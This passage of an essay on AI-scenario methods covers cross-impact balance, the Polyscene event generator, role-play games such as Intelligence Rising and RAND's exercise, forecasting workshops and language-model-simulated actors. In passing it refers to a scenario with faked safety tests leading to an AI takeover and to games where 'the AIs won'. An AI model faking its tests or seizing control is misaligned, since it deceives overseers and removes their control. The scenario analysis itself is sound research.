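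A consistent scenario is also not necessarily likely, and it does not show how long changes take. The government in the table might take ten years to reach its consistent state. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) object in *Polyscene* that cross-impact balance produces an end state, not a sequence of events. Their program, also called Polyscene, starts with a list of actors, their goals and their possible actions, and generates chains of events up to a chosen length.

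Polyscene can also enforce rules that must hold throughout a story. In a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, only a united group of oil producers can sustain an embargo. A writer who checked each event separately might have the producers impose an embargo and later split, but forget to end it. An AI story could go wrong in the same way if a ban on large training runs stayed in force after the inspectors left.

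Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on the relations among six countries as of 1 January 2021. Within five events, it put 5 of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include those three only about 2 percent of the time. But the program had information on which countries were already on bad terms, and its designers knew which wars had happened. The program can also use only the actions somebody has listed, which matters for sleepwalk bias because an actor will never respond to a danger if nobody has listed a response.

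### Does the rescue work?

The Halcyon story could also have a happier ending. In October one of the safety staff tells the press about the faked tests. In November the United States and China agree to switch off their largest datacentres, inspectors confirm the shutdown, and the takeover never happens.

The actors are no longer passive, but their rescue needs a motive, the means and enough time. China has a motive, since it is behind and might lose the race anyway. The American government has a weaker one because it would give up a lead, and the president in *AI 2027* refuses a similar offer for that reason. The inspectors need equipment that can detect what a datacentre's chips are doing, and the story leaves out where it came from. The two governments also have only a month to believe the leak, negotiate and carry out the deal. Without further explanation, this ending makes the opposite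 error to sleepwalk bias, because its actors respond more effectively than is plausible.

The AI Futures Project had the same problem with one of its own scenarios. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which it published in October 2025, describes how the team wanted the United States and China in the story to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it. The change also affected which policies they thought governments should pursue now.

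AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing an AI policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, answering "what happens next?" at every step. If they can't, the proposal probably has a serious weakness. One example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. It might prevent some risky products, but the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects the crucial decision in *AI 2027*, which is whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 with a Chinese rival two months behind. The post grants that liability could matter much more in a different scenario, such as one about criminals misusing AI.

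The post also suggests asking, "Is the world in equilibrium?" In an equilibrium, every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. Real actors may fail to do this because they are ignorant, can't coordinate or haven't thought of an option, but the author should then state the reason, as in the fourth step of the check. The Halcyon author would have to explain both why Europe ignores the port and why neither country secretly keeps a datacentre running after November.

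One reader objected that the test fails for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to follow whim more than anyone's interests. The reader thought a personal insult from China's leader could completely change American AI policy, even though the country's incentives would stay the same. AI Futures Project replied that it used the question as a sanity check and did not believe the world was in equilibrium. A plan may depend on a president acting irrationally if its author gives a good argument that he will. This reply is reasonable, but it requires the author to predict whims, which is harder than predicting interests. The author could write one version for each likely whim and see whether the ending changes.

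A scenario also implies who has the authority to decide and who can overrule them. A story in which "the government" pauses AI may leave out which official can order a pause and whether a court would block it. For example, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, so a forecaster who considered only what the Pentagon wanted would have been wrong about the result.

People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, so writing a detailed story about the future may lead an author to believe in it. The story's details also all appear equally certain, since an author can't easily write that a president nationalises AI "with 38 percent probability". The AI Futures Project recommends writing several scenarios and looking for policies that would work in many of them.

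### Giving the roles to real people

An author working alone has to imagine every actor, and may give less thought to those that matter less to the plot. Role-play exercises assign each actor to someone who can focus on that actor alone. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments such as the United States and China, and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. The game began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and got firmer rules a year later. Its three lead facilitators have described what they learned from games between September 2020 and July 2024.

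In the games, technology companies generally ended up in a race, and they emphasised safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The games could also end in very different ways.

The race is weak evidence about real companies, because the game gives every team the goal of developing radically transformative AI. The attacks are more informative, because players can pursue that goal without bombing a competitor, and some chose to bomb one. This gives some support to the criticism that China is too passive at the end of *AI 2027*. But the findings come from what facilitators remembered and considered important, and a military strike is easier to remember than uneventful negotiations.

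The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop game in which players pursue the goals of their assigned roles. One participant compared two versions. In the first, the American president was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expected. The United States led an agreement to pause, and humanity won easily. In the second, the Chinese government had those qualities instead, while American companies and officials behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily.

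China saw the danger in the second game, but it had less computing power and influence, and nothing to offer an American government that didn't want a deal. Checking only whether anyone was paying attention would have missed these constraints. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. One run of each version can suggest which actor matters most, but it can't show how often either ending would occur.

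The research organisation RAND has tested American officials' options in more detail. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which participants advise the president and someone plays the National Security Advisor. The participants first learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

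Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be better at judging such claims. They often recommended investing more money and relaxing energy regulations. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Both groups were reacting to the same news, so an author who writes only that "the government responds" leaves out the most important part, which is how it responds.

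Predd and colleagues also found that participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants in an exercise can simply recommend this, but real officials would have to get past lawyers, budget rules and colleagues who disagree.

Games can also make institutions look faster than they are by fitting into one meeting the work of noticing a danger, agreeing that it is real and deciding what to do. Those steps took up the first 12 months of the 18-month response lag worked out earlier. Organisers could correct for this by making each order take effect several turns later. They should not always add the full year, since the White House obtained voluntary agreements on testing about a month after Mythos appeared.

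People who volunteer to play probably know and care more about AI than the politicians they represent, so they are likely to react more strongly than those politicians would. But players can also be too cautious, as Kokotajlo thought China was, and they don't feel the fear of a minister whose own city is at risk.

A few games can miss an important reaction. If a government would ban AI development in 39 percent of games, the chance of seeing no ban in six independent games is 0.61⁶, or about 5 percent. Role-play is more useful for finding reactions that an author forgot than for estimating how likely they are.

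### Asking forecasters about policy

Forecasters can, in principle, supply the missing probabilities. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and AI experts. They started from four scenarios for 2030 and asked what would push the world towards each one. They then picked about 20 of the most important developments, identified American policies and agreements between companies that could affect them, and wrote forecasting questions. One question was whether more than ten developers would be near the forefront of AI in 2030. The median forecast was 51 or 68 percent, depending on what the government did about computing hardware.

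Only five or six people answered each question on average, so one changed answer could noticeably move the median. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative. *Convergence Analysis* gives broader reasons for caution. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, though an analysis of a different set of AI questions was more favourable. In a later tournament, experts and superforecasters debated extinction risk from AI for months without reaching similar estimates.

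The Metaculus workshop also produced a story that explains its rescue unusually well. In it, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to hack and blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outcry leads the United States to propose a treaty against very large training runs. China resists at first, but joins because its access to AI chips depends on it. The treaty is enforceable because the chips can be tracked and switched off remotely, which lets other countries check on China. But the story assumes that China is at least five years behind. In reality, its best developers were only months behind by 2026, which would make the offer of chips less persuasive.

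Forecasts that depend on a policy are easy to misread, because governments don't adopt policies at random. Suppose there is an even chance of a serious accident. After an accident, the risk of catastrophe is 0.4 without a new law, and a law passes with probability 0.8. If there is no accident, the risk is 0.1 and a law passes with probability 0.2. In both cases the law cuts the risk by a quarter. The correct forecasts are then

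risk if a law passes = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.255

risk if no law passes = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

The law always makes the world safer, but it appears to make the world more dangerous because most laws pass after accidents. A forecasting question can avoid this by describing the situation first, for example by asking about the risk with and without a law *after* an accident like the one in Rotterdam.

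### Can language models play the actors?

Language models make it cheap to repeat an exercise many times. *Rehearsing the Future* describes a free single-player game in which AI simulates an election misinformation crisis. Its designers wanted more people to practise making decisions in a crisis, since ordinary tabletop exercises are expensive and mostly open to elites. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines a simulated panel of experts with cross-impact balance. It adds random shocks, and each run produces one path from 2025 to 2050, so analysts can see whether a consistent scenario still holds when events don't go as expected.

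But a thousand runs of the same model are not independent, because they share the model's biases. If a model gives the government too little initiative because much of the fiction and commentary in its training data does so, repeating the game will reproduce this sleepwalk bias and only make the result look more precise. Training a model to be cooperative could cause the opposite problem by making simulated ministers settle their differences too easily. Abdelwahed and colleagues also note that stories written by language models often read smoothly but are inconsistent.

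Researchers can look for these errors by replaying past events with known outcomes. They could give a model the news about Mythos available in April 2026, ask it to play the White House, and compare its decisions with the order Trump signed in June. The model's training data must not include any later news, or it may simply repeat the real outcome. One match would prove little, but if the model kept its officials passive across many such cases, it would have the same bias the exercise was supposed to correct.
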